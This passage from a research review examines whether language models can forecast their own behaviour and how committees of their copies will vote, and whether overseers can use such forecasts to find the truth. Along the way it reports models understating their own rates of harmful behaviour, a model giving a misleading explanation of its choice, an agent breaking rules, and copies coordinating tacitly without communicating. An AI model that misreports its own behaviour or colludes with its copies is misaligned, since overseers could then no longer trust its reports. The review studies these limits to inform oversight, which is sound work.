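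Blandfort and Pawar estimated the noise ceiling on these correlations by treating the measured rates as true, simulating pairs of repeat measurements with the same number of samples, and correlating the two sets in each pair. The ceiling is the square root of the average correlation. If repeat measurements correlate at 0.64, for example, even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.80. They dropped six of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because repeat measurements correlated below 0.5, and nine more because the model never showed the behaviour. In the remaining 93, forecasts based on the exact items typically reached 27 percent of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain most of the failure.

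A model also cannot show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation of a model's rates with the other models' average and c is the ceiling on that correlation. For example, if r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 0.44. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, so the lack of an own-model advantage there is weak evidence against self-knowledge. It was about 0.97 for rule-breaking by the airline agent, but that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the forecaster saw just the start of each conversation. The bias evaluation is a better test, with a share of 0.76, 33 conditions and complete information. Forecasts there correlated at +0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or about AI in general.

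Asking models about themselves changed the level of their forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description forecast rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after they had seen the test results. They found that models asked about "you" often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and forecast exactly zero. Models asked about a typical assistant more often estimated a frequency. If models also do this when forecasting committees of their copies, they will underestimate how many copies would vote for something that reflects badly on them.

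The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models'. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Some of the frontier models made more accurate forecasts when they reasoned, but they improved about as much on questions about AI in general.

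Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen predictions before scoring the test data. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failed predictions was that the own-model advantage would be larger on exam accuracy and forbidden tools, a pattern that had appeared in the tuning data but did not appear in the test data.

### Training a model on its own record

Models might be able to learn self-knowledge they lack, so Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. They chose a trait that varies between models, which is how much more readily a model affirms a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". After training, all four models predicted this gap better on types of question left out of the training.

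But the training also changed the gap the models were learning to predict. In Qwen2.5-72B it moved by about 12 points on average. The trained model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so they partly described the model as it was before training. Gemma-4-31B's gap moved by only 5 points, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour equally well. An overseer could avoid the problem by keeping the original model for the committee and using the trained one only to forecast, but the forecaster would then no longer be a copy of the voters.

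Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its next reply rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2 to 70.2 percent. But the trained models hardly improved at forecasting their own rates from a description, with Llama's correlation going from +0.18 to +0.19 and Qwen's from +0.13 to +0.20.

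Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the information behind a single reply is already present in the computation that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. A rate across many situations is not present in any one computation. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

### Evidence for an own-model advantage

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help another model predict its answers. The first model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the fraction of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent, the explanation has removed 6 of every 30 errors,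 a score of 20 percent. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

To test whether models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). This advantage is small. If the model making the predictions is right 70 percent of the time without help, it amounts to about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, although the Gemma models had an advantage too and they do not reason before answering.

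A model can also explain itself better than an outsider can, even without examining anything internal, because the considerations that seem important to it will tend to drive its next answer too. Some explanations were still badly misleading. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting four men die by saying it would not actively intervene, then intervened when the victims were women.

Naphade and colleagues found that, even without fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, averaged over their benchmark (p = 0.021). However, two of the benchmark's tasks are not forecasts. In one, a model works out which version of a question produced its reply, and in the other, a fresh copy guesses a secret word from clues another copy wrote. Shared habits of wording could help with both tasks.

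Naphade and colleagues' ethical-dilemma task is more relevant to committees. When GPT-5.2 quickly predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its quick choices were. They take this as proof that the model has inside access to its longer decision, but a prediction prompt might help just by making the model less extreme. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for a perfect match and heavily penalises overconfidence. If reasoning copies split 70–30 and quick choices split 95–5, the divergence is 0.32. A prompt that only softened the quick split to 80–20 would cut the divergence to 0.03, even if the model knew nothing about what its reasoning would contain. Asking the model what AI systems in general would choose after reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

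A game in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests self-prediction without asking the model to describe itself. The model is told that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, and it has to pick a different one without seeing the earlier answer. To succeed, it has to predict what another run of itself answered. Several models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that the earlier answer had been lost. For two of the four models whose probabilities were available, the answers also became more random, so those models may have been adding noise instead of predicting themselves. The game had no outside model for comparison.

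### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The studies differ in what the model has to predict, and the size of the own-model advantage differs with it.

| Study | What has to be predicted | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short reply | 13 and 17 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a challenge would change the reply | None |
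| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit to the prompt would change a behaviour | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | The answer to a similar question, from an explanation | 1.7 to 4.3 points of the errors removed |
| Blandfort and Pawar | The rate of a behaviour across many prompts | 0.02 in correlation |

The scales are not comparable, but the first and last rows do not contradict each other. Some fine-tuned models learned to predict single replies without learning to forecast rates, which is the best evidence that these are separate abilities.

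A model does not reliably predict its own behaviour better than an outsider does, even when the prediction concerns a single prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, a model sees one of its own conversations and predicts whether a particular edit would change what it did. The researchers check the prediction by running the original and edited prompts repeatedly, and count a change only if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on such records, predicted each other as well as themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage, though one pair of models showed it.

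Self-simulation could also explain this. To predict whether an edit or a challenge changes its answer, a model would have to simulate two replies and compare them, which is harder than simulating one. The models may also have been too small, since GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in the original test either.

Part of the dispute is over whether models monitor their own internal states, which is more than a forecast requires. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns of activity for particular concepts to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that a model can notice something odd without monitoring its own states. In its tests, four open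 models often reported an internal intervention when the researchers had only changed the prompt. The paper accepts that the results of Binder and colleagues show privileged access, but not that they show the model represents its own states as such. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes checking inside the model whether a decision and the report about it use the same computation.

A forecast of the committee's vote can be useful without passing these stricter tests. A forecast that is accurate only because the copy making it resembles the voters is just as useful, provided it beats the simpler methods of answering the question once or running a few copies.

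The copies in a committee usually all answer the same prompt, so a vote on a short answer is closer to the task where Binder and colleagues found a large advantage than to the rates that Blandfort and Pawar measured. When the copies reason at length first, the distribution of answers depends on many different chains of reasoning, and a quick internal simulation of one reply may not capture it. The ethical-dilemma result is the most direct evidence for that case, but so far it could reflect either knowledge of the reasoning or just a less extreme guess.

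## Can a model say how its copies' answers will split?

A model may be able to predict its own most likely reply without being able to predict how 25 copies would divide. To forecast a vote share, it also has to estimate how probable its other answers are. Researchers have rarely asked models for such a forecast directly. Naphade and colleagues did so in their ethical-dilemma task, but in most other experiments researchers asked for something related, such as a list of possible answers or a statement of confidence.

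### Describing the spread in words

Kirchhof and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether 20 models could describe their own answer distributions in a short text. To score a text against 50 sampled answers, they built a measure called SelfReflect. It rests on a definition of a perfect summary, which is one that reveals as much about the model's next answer as the samples do:

I(samples; next answer) = I(summary; next answer)

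Here I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The measure checks this with a fill-in-the-blank test. The researchers draw a fresh answer from the model and hide one word of it. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 samples. If the summary carries the same information as the samples, the judge should give each candidate word the same probability both times. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions, so a lower score is better.

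Suppose 35 of 50 copies credit the telephone to Bell and 15 to Meucci. After reading the samples, the judge gives Meucci a probability of about 30 percent. After reading a summary that mentions only Bell, it might give Meucci 2 percent, so the two guesses are far apart. A summary such as "probably Bell, possibly Meucci" would bring them closer together.

The measure detects fairly fine differences. It ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities on 94 percent of questions, and a summary with percentages above a bare list of the same answers on 83 percent. On multiple-choice questions, where the true distance is easy to calculate, its rankings were noisy for single questions but matched the ranking by true distance when averaged over 1,000 questions.

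The models answered 3,000 factual questions from three datasets. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000. The plain answer is the model's usual reply, with no mention of alternatives. For the unaided summary, the model reasoned about the possible answers and then summarised them. In the last column, it summarised ten of its own sampled answers.

| Model | Plain answer | Unaided summary | Summary of ten samples |
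|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 108 | 91 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | 96 | 86 |

All six models described their distributions worse when they tried to list the possibilities than when they just answered the question. A few small models did better with an unaided summary, by two points at most. Sampling first helped nearly every model. Using 20 samples instead of 10 improved scores by about a point at most for the models in the table. The scores have no natural unit, but for comparison, people who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, while the model scored 88 on the same questions.

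The plain answer does well because copies often agree. On half the questions, all copies of Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer, so the plain answer was the best possible summary. The unaided summaries often listed alternatives that the copies never gave. In a closer look at Qwen2.5 72B, this happened on 36 percent of questions, while the plain answer left out a real split on 46 percent.

The extra alternatives helped slightly on one dataset, where the correct answer appeared in 74 percent of the unaided summaries and 71 percent of the plain answers. The models seem to have listed answers that might be true instead of answers they would give. This may be because they were prompted for all the possible answers to the question, not for a forecast of what other copies would reply. The experiment therefore directly tests whether a model can describe the distribution of its answers, but tests only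 indirectly whether it can forecast a vote.

It also shows that a model can report a split once it has seen one. The model fails when it has to work out the distribution without sampling. Sampling was fairly quick here because the answers were short and the software drew them in parallel. For the standard models, ten samples and a summary took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for an unaided summary with reasoning. On questions like these, an overseer would do better to run ten copies than to ask one copy to predict their answers.

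### Forecasting how often something will happen

Zeng and colleagues ask for frequencies more directly. Their benchmark has nine main types of question about a model's own behaviour, drawn from mathematics, coding, safety and social-bias datasets. Two are particularly relevant to committees. In one, the model predicts whether an edit to a prompt will change its most common answer. In the other, it predicts how often a feature, such as a particular kind of code, will appear across many of its answers to the same prompt.

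Each forecast is scored against a *dummy predictor*, which uses the model's average behavior but no information about the specific question. A model's *skill* is its score minus the dummy's. Zero skill means the model's forecasts are no better than the dummy's, and negative skill means they are worse.

Zeng and colleagues give an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that measures how deeply parentheses are nested. The model forecast a 0.92 probability that its code would call at least one function from a list of built-in ones, reasoning that programmers usually track the maximum depth with the built-in function max(). But only one of five runs called a listed function, a rate of 0.20. The other four updated the maximum by hand, an alternative the model had mentioned but dismissed as rare. The score for a frequency forecast is one minus the squared error, so this forecast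 scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

Five runs is a small sample, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain this miss. If the true rate were 0.92, only about one set of five runs in 5,000 would have one or no runs that call a listed function. The true rate is still very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 72 percent. Zeng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate failure, so it is weak evidence of how often such misses occur.

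Noise matters more when the copies are closely divided. In another example, Opus 4.7 had to find the largest element in a list, and two of five runs used a loop. After an edit that asked for variables with names like "for_" and "while_", all five did. The model had predicted no change, so it scored zero. But if the true chance of a loop before the edit was 40 percent, there was a 32 percent chance that most runs in a fresh set of five without the edit would use a loop, which would have made the same forecast correct.

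A case with ten runs per prompt gives clearer evidence. The problem asked for two people's combined weight, and the answer was 623. The edit added a note giving one person's recorded weight as a pound less than the problem implied. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Opus 4.7 in three. All three models had predicted that their answer would stay the same because they would trust the calculation over the note. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong about their most common answer. Opus 4.7 was right about its own, but a yes/no forecast could not show that three copies in ten would disagree.

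In these examples, the models seem to work out a good answer and then assume that their copies will give it. Opus 4.7 did something similar on a multiple-choice question after seeing the official answer. It forecast a 60 percent chance of choosing that answer, but all five runs chose "not enough information". Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that models asked about themselves often state a policy instead of estimating a frequency.

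The overall scores are weaker evidence about vote shares than the examples are. To save money, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once for their ranking of 18 models, at temperature zero unless the provider required another setting. A run at temperature zero shows only the model's most likely behaviour, so a model that correctly forecast a 60 percent rate would score worse because the measured rate was 100 percent. The ranking therefore mostly tests whether a model can predict its most likely behaviour.

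The best average skill was +0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1, out of a maximum of +1. Even that figure may overstate the models' skill. In one of the nine tasks, the model writes out its predicted reply, and in another it proposes an edit that will change its answer. The dummy scores zero on both, so any success counts as skill. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged +0.108 across all nine tasks. It scored +0.489 and +0.572 on those two, but averaged slightly below zero on the other seven.

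### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models to predict their own behaviour. They collected examples from roughly 100 datasets, none of them used in the benchmark, and recorded how each model responded to the prompts and edits. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded accurate predictions and correct formatting.

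The table shows skill before and after training on all the task types together. The third row covers a related task, forecasting how often a run of the original prompt and a run of the edited prompt will give different answers.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | −0.007 to +0.092 | +0.108 to +0.120 | +0.080 to +0.127 |
| Whether an edit changes the most common answer | −0.107 to −0.003 | −0.068 to −0.089 | +0.082 to −0.027 |
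| How often answers differ after an edit | −0.110 to −0.015 | −0.069 to −0.073 | −0.048 to −0.040 |
| How often a feature appears | −0.116 to −0.006 | +0.050 to +0.056 | −0.103 to −0.037 |

Training raised the averages for all three models but hardly helped on the tasks closest to forecasting a committee. Only one of the nine scores in the lower three rows ended above zero. Llama improved most, from well below the dummy to roughly level with it. It could have done that just by learning how often its answers usually change, without learning to tell one question from another.

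Part of the overall gain also came from better formatting, because the benchmark gives the worst possible score to any reply that the software cannot read, and training made such replies rarer. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions accounted for 38 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement, 45 percent of Llama's and 88 percent of Qwen's, though Qwen improved least.

There is better evidence that models can learn which edits will change their answers. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama to imitate example forecasts of how likely an edit was to change its answer. They tested it on new problems from the same collection and measured the *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to an edit that changed the answer than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Llama scored 0.708 when the examples contained only a probability and 0.728 when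 they first spelled out the model's replies to both prompts. With the same change, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.719 to 0.757. Writing out the expected replies seems to help a little, which fits the self-simulation account of how models predict themselves.

Like correlation, AUROC does not penalise percentages that are all too high. The training also made Llama often write gibberish on the benchmark's other tasks, and its average skill fell to −0.069. Reinforcement learning on the same type of question raised it to +0.070.

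The trained models' advantage in predicting themselves depended on the pairing. After Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had both trained on forecasting how often answers differ, each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, compared with GPT-OSS-20B's 0.067, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.125 on its own, compared with Qwen's 0.085. But when Zeng and colleagues paired Qwen with Llama, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself.

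### Confidence as a forecast of agreement

Developers often ask a model how confident it is in its answer. If it says "90 percent", it is estimating the chance that the answer is right, which can differ greatly from the share of copies that would agree. For example, a model could give the same answer every time and correctly regard it as a guess. Reporting 30 percent confidence would then be a good forecast of correctness, even though all of the copies would agree.

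Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with the agreement among real runs. They put questions from 17 subject areas and tests to three open reasoning models, drew ten answers per question, and had the model state its confidence with each. Agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. They scored both measures by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, here in percent:

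| Measure | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from one run | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Agreement among two runs | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement among five runs | 76.1 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Agreement among eight runs | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Confidence and agreement, two runs | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Confidence and agreement, eight runs | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Outside mathematics, one statement of confidence identified correct answers about as well as agreement among five runs. Since each run of a reasoning model can be long, using one statement of confidence to flag possible errors takes less compute than comparing five runs. But these scores measure how well each method identifies correct answers, so they don't show whether a copy can forecast how the others will vote.

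The relevant evidence here is the correlation between confidence and agreement. Del and colleagues measured it with *Kendall's tau*, which compares how two measures rank pairs of questions. It is 1 if the rankings always match and −1 if they are always reversed. The correlation was low with few runs and rose as they added more. It was lowest in mathematics. They interpret the rise as a sign that the two measures were increasingly capturing the same kind of uncertainty.

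More runs reduce noise, which could produce the same rise. With two runs, agreement can only be 50 or 100 percent, so it can only sort questions into two groups. The confidence figure is an average over the runs that gave the most common answer, so it also becomes steadier with more runs. A proper test of forecasting would compare one copy's stated confidence with the agreement among many other copies.

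The benefit of combining confidence and agreement also suggests that they differ. Together, confidence and agreement from two runs beat agreement among eight runs in every field. In mathematics, confidence still added nine points when eight runs were available. It should add less with that many real runs if it were only a rough forecast of agreement. Some of the gain may come from smoothing out a coarse count, but confidence probably also contains information about correctness that agreement lacks.

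An overseer also can't take the percentages literally. AUROC doesn't depend on their scale, and Del and colleagues chose it partly because models often overstate or understate their confidence. The AUROC varied with the wording of the request, ranging from 67.6 to 73.8 in mathematics across six ways of asking for a confidence rating.

### Matching a copy without talking to it

A model might anticipate its copies' choices even if it cannot estimate how often they will make each one. Coordination games test this through the choices players make. Each player picks an option without communicating, and they win only if they all pick the same one. People asked to match a stranger's number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such conspicuous choices *focal points*.

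Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came in three forms. Players either picked any option they liked, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to coordinate with the partner. If n players choose among m options and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers choosing each, the score is

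m × Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen players match. Multiplying by m makes the score about 1 for random choices, and it reaches 5 if everyone picks the same one of five options. The results for people and two families of large models were:

| Experiment and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
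| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did about as well as people or better when they tried to coordinate, but they had already matched often when they had no reason to match. People's scores rose by 0.73 and 0.98 when they switched from picking to coordinating, while the models' scores rose by between 0.15 and 0.29. Most of the models' success therefore seems to come from shared habits. People appear to have set aside their own preferences and thought about what others would choose.

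Trying to coordinate sometimes lowered the models' scores. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money when they had to coordinate, and their score rose from 1.46 to 4.33. The models' score fell from 2.80 when they simply picked to 2.71 when they tried to coordinate. More reasoning did not generally help either. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list.

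Forecasting the split could in principle help copies match much more often. Suppose each copy picks one of two options 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Two copies choosing independently at these rates match 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If one copy forecasts the split and always picks the more common option, they match 60 percent of the time. If both do this, they always match. The modest gains from the instruction to coordinate suggest that the models made little use of any such forecasts.

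However, the experiment did not use exact copies. The scores combine several models from each family, and the prompt described the partner only as "another LLM". The researchers also varied the order of the options. On one question, the models chose the first option almost every time, often on the assumption that another model would do the same. This works if both players see the same list. But if a five-option question had three equally common versions, each with a different option first, a model that always chose the first option would score 5 within each version and only 1.6 across all three combined. The pooled scores may therefore understate how well copies coordinate on an identical prompt.

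Changing the order of the options could also help separate habit from forecasting. A researcher could give one copy a list and tell it that its partner saw the same options in a different order. The copy would choose the first option on its own list if it followed its habit, or the first option on its partner's list if it anticipated its partner's habit.

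## Does forecasting the vote help to find the truth?

Even if a model could forecast its committee's vote well, the forecast would help an overseer find the right answer only if the vote tends to be right, or if the gap between the forecast and the vote reveals something about the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested both possibilities and found little support for either. Their evidence that models forecast votes well is also weaker than their conclusions suggest.

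### Predicting votes and predicting facts

The five open models in the experiment ranged from Gemma-3-4B, with 4 billion weights, to Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: BoolQ, which tests general facts; Com2Sense, which asks whether everyday scenarios make sense; and Predict-the-Future, which asks about events after the models' training data ended. Another 35 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam. The models voted, forecast the vote, and stated their confidence in an answer.

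Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that the forecasts correlated strongly with the actual vote shares, while confidence correlated only weakly with being right. They conclude that models predict what other models will say much better than they identify what is true. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a retitled version of the same work for ICML 2026, also concludes that polling models usually does not make their answers more truthful.

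The strong correlation seems at odds with the SelfReflect results, in which models described their own answer distributions badly unless they sampled first, but the two findings could both hold. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give no coefficient for the correlation, and each point in their graph of forecasts against votes is one model's average over a whole benchmark. Averages can match even when every forecast is wrong. If one question gets 20 percent yes votes and another gets 80, a model that forecasts 80 for the first and 20 for the second has an average forecast of 50, the same as the average vote.

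The forecasts were also not compared with a baseline that uses the model's own answer as the forecast. Since the copies usually agreed, this baseline would probably have correlated strongly with the votes too.

Votes are easier to predict than facts because a model that leans towards yes has some evidence about how its copies will vote, whether or not yes is correct. On Predict-the-Future, single answers were right between 49 and 53 percent of the time, so the models had almost no knowledge for their confidence to reflect, but they could still have forecast the votes.

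### The Surprisingly Popular rule

A forecast can be useful even when the majority is wrong, if some voters expect the majority to make that mistake. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used this idea in 2017 in the *Surprisingly Popular* rule. Every voter gives an answer and forecasts how everyone will vote. The rule picks the answer whose share of the votes is larger than the voters' average forecast.

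The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' version, 80 percent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 percent of people to agree. The other 20 percent know the answer, but also know that most people don't, so they forecast 80 percent yes. The average forecast is

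0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent yes

Yes gets 80 percent of the votes and no gets 20 percent. The voters forecast 8 percent for no, so no gets more votes than forecast and the rule correctly picks it.

The informed voters have to know both the answer and that others will get it wrong. If they assumed that nearly everyone had heard of Harrisburg and so forecast a 10 percent yes vote, the average forecast would fall to 78 percent. The actual yes vote of 80 percent would exceed that, and the rule would pick the wrong answer.

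Copies of one model may have no informed minority among them. The people who say no in the Philadelphia example know something that the others don't, whereas copies that say no may just have drawn different random numbers. In that case, both groups would make the same forecasts on average. Suppose each copy says yes with probability 0.68 and every copy correctly forecasts 68 percent. The actual share of yes votes will land above or below 68 percent by chance, so the rule will choose between yes and no almost at random.

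The rule doesn't reliably find the truth when forecasts are biased. In the invented example about 3,599, 68 percent of the copies wrongly said that the number was prime, and the forecast was 90 percent, so the rule would have correctly picked "no." But if a model always overestimates the winner's share, the rule will pick the less popular answer every time, even when the majority is right. When the copies are unanimous, the rule can only repeat their answer, because any forecast below 100 percent makes that answer surprisingly popular.

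Copies that reason at length might do better, because a copy that finds that 3,599 is 59 × 61 has information that the others lack. Suppose 8 of 25 copies find the factors, account for how easy they are to miss, and forecast that 70 percent will vote yes. The other 17 vote yes and forecast 95 percent. The average forecast for yes is 87 percent, but only 68 percent vote yes, so the rule correctly picks no. This works only if each copy forecasts after reasoning about the question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected votes and forecasts in separate prompts and asked for the forecast as bare numbers, which made an informed minority harder to detect.

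### What happened when models used it

On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the rule did about as badly as a majority vote. These are the percentages of correct answers at temperature 1:

| Model | One copy | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
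| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

One question is worth about three points, so the largest difference between the last two columns is about two questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried the rule in reverse, picking the answer that was less popular than forecast, and report that this scored 80 percent. They used the reversed rule only as a diagnostic and do not recommend it. In an appendix, they write that the normal rule "yields large gains" on these questions, but their table shows that it averages 19 percent across the five models. The reversed rule would therefore average about 81 percent, which fits the main text.

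Reversing the plain majority vote would also have scored about 81 percent, so the 80 percent doesn't show that the forecasts contained hidden knowledge. The score is probably due to how the exam's makers chose the questions. They discarded questions that leading models of the time could already answer, and when those models all get a yes/no question wrong, the opposite answer is right. Choosing the opposite of the models' answer therefore works on this exam but would fail on most others. On BoolQ, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82 percent with the normal rule, so the reversed rule would have scored 18 percent.

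Another of the paper's results looks doubtful. On Com2Sense, a single copy of GPT-OSS-20B was right 62.5 percent of the time, but the majority vote was right only 38.9 percent of the time. For both figures to be true, at least 39 percent of the copies, on average, must have been right on the questions that the majority got wrong. With votes that close, a fresh committee would reverse the result about one time in eight, but changing the temperature changed the winner in only 1.5 percent of cases on this benchmark. The software dropped unclear replies and counted ties as "false", which may explain part of the difference.

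*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the Surprisingly Popular rule mathematically. It estimates from past answers how likely one model is to answer yes when another does, rather than asking models for forecasts. The paper proves that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the Surprisingly Popular rule. It attributes this to models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct. The proof assumes that every model does at least as well as random guessing, and all five models in the table above fail that condition.

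They then propose their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, which differs from the reversed rule that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried. For a yes/no question, it calculates the forecast that each voter would have implied by giving the other answer, and compares the votes with that forecast. It generally beat majority voting in tests on committees of different models.

Ai and colleagues prove that no rule for combining answers from copies of a single model beats a majority vote, as long as the copies' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Copies usually violate this condition because some questions are harder for all of them. Suppose 90 percent of copies are right on half of the yes/no questions, but only 20 percent are right on the other half. If 5 of 25 copies say yes, either the question is easy and the answer is no, or the question is hard and the answer is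 yes. The second is three times as likely, so the overseer should side with the five. But the overseer can't work this out from the votes alone, without knowing how often most copies get a question wrong.

*Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, is an earlier method related to the Surprisingly Popular rule. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its forecast shares, and adds a bonus for accurate forecasts. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 1.1 before the bonus and "yes" scores about −0.1. Prelec designed the method so that people who want a high score do best by answering honestly.

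Liu tested several versions on 871 code-review items judged by four language models in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The differences were statistically significant but involved very few items. The reported p-values of 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039 are what an exact test gives when the vote alone is right on six, eight and nine items, and the version alone is right on none. A test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

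The methods did improve calibration, lowering the average gap between stated probability and accuracy by 21 to 32 percent compared with the vote. Liu attributes this to a shrinking effect, which moderates extreme scores but sometimes changes a correct answer. So forecasts may help an overseer decide how much to trust a vote even if they don't help to correct it. But the voters were four different models, and copies of one model would have even less independent information.

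### How often agreement is wrong

Even a perfect forecast of the vote is no better evidence about the truth than the vote itself. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how good the vote is as evidence, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each person ran 50 copies per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

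The correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive for every model and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The next table shows how often the majority was correct on GPQA when agreement was high, in percent. The Claude figures come from a smaller follow-up with 48 questions and ten copies per question.

| Model | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in those cases | Majority wrong overall |
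|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 59 | 28 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 48 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 36 | 42 |

For GPT-4.1, learning that at least 80 percent of the copies agree lowers the chance that the majority is wrong by only four percentage points. Its copies agree so often that agreement hardly separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. Agreement was more informative for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus, which had an error rate of 20 percent when its copies agreed and 37 percent overall. In both families, the largest model's copies agreed most often, but that model was not the most accurate. Ding suggests that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

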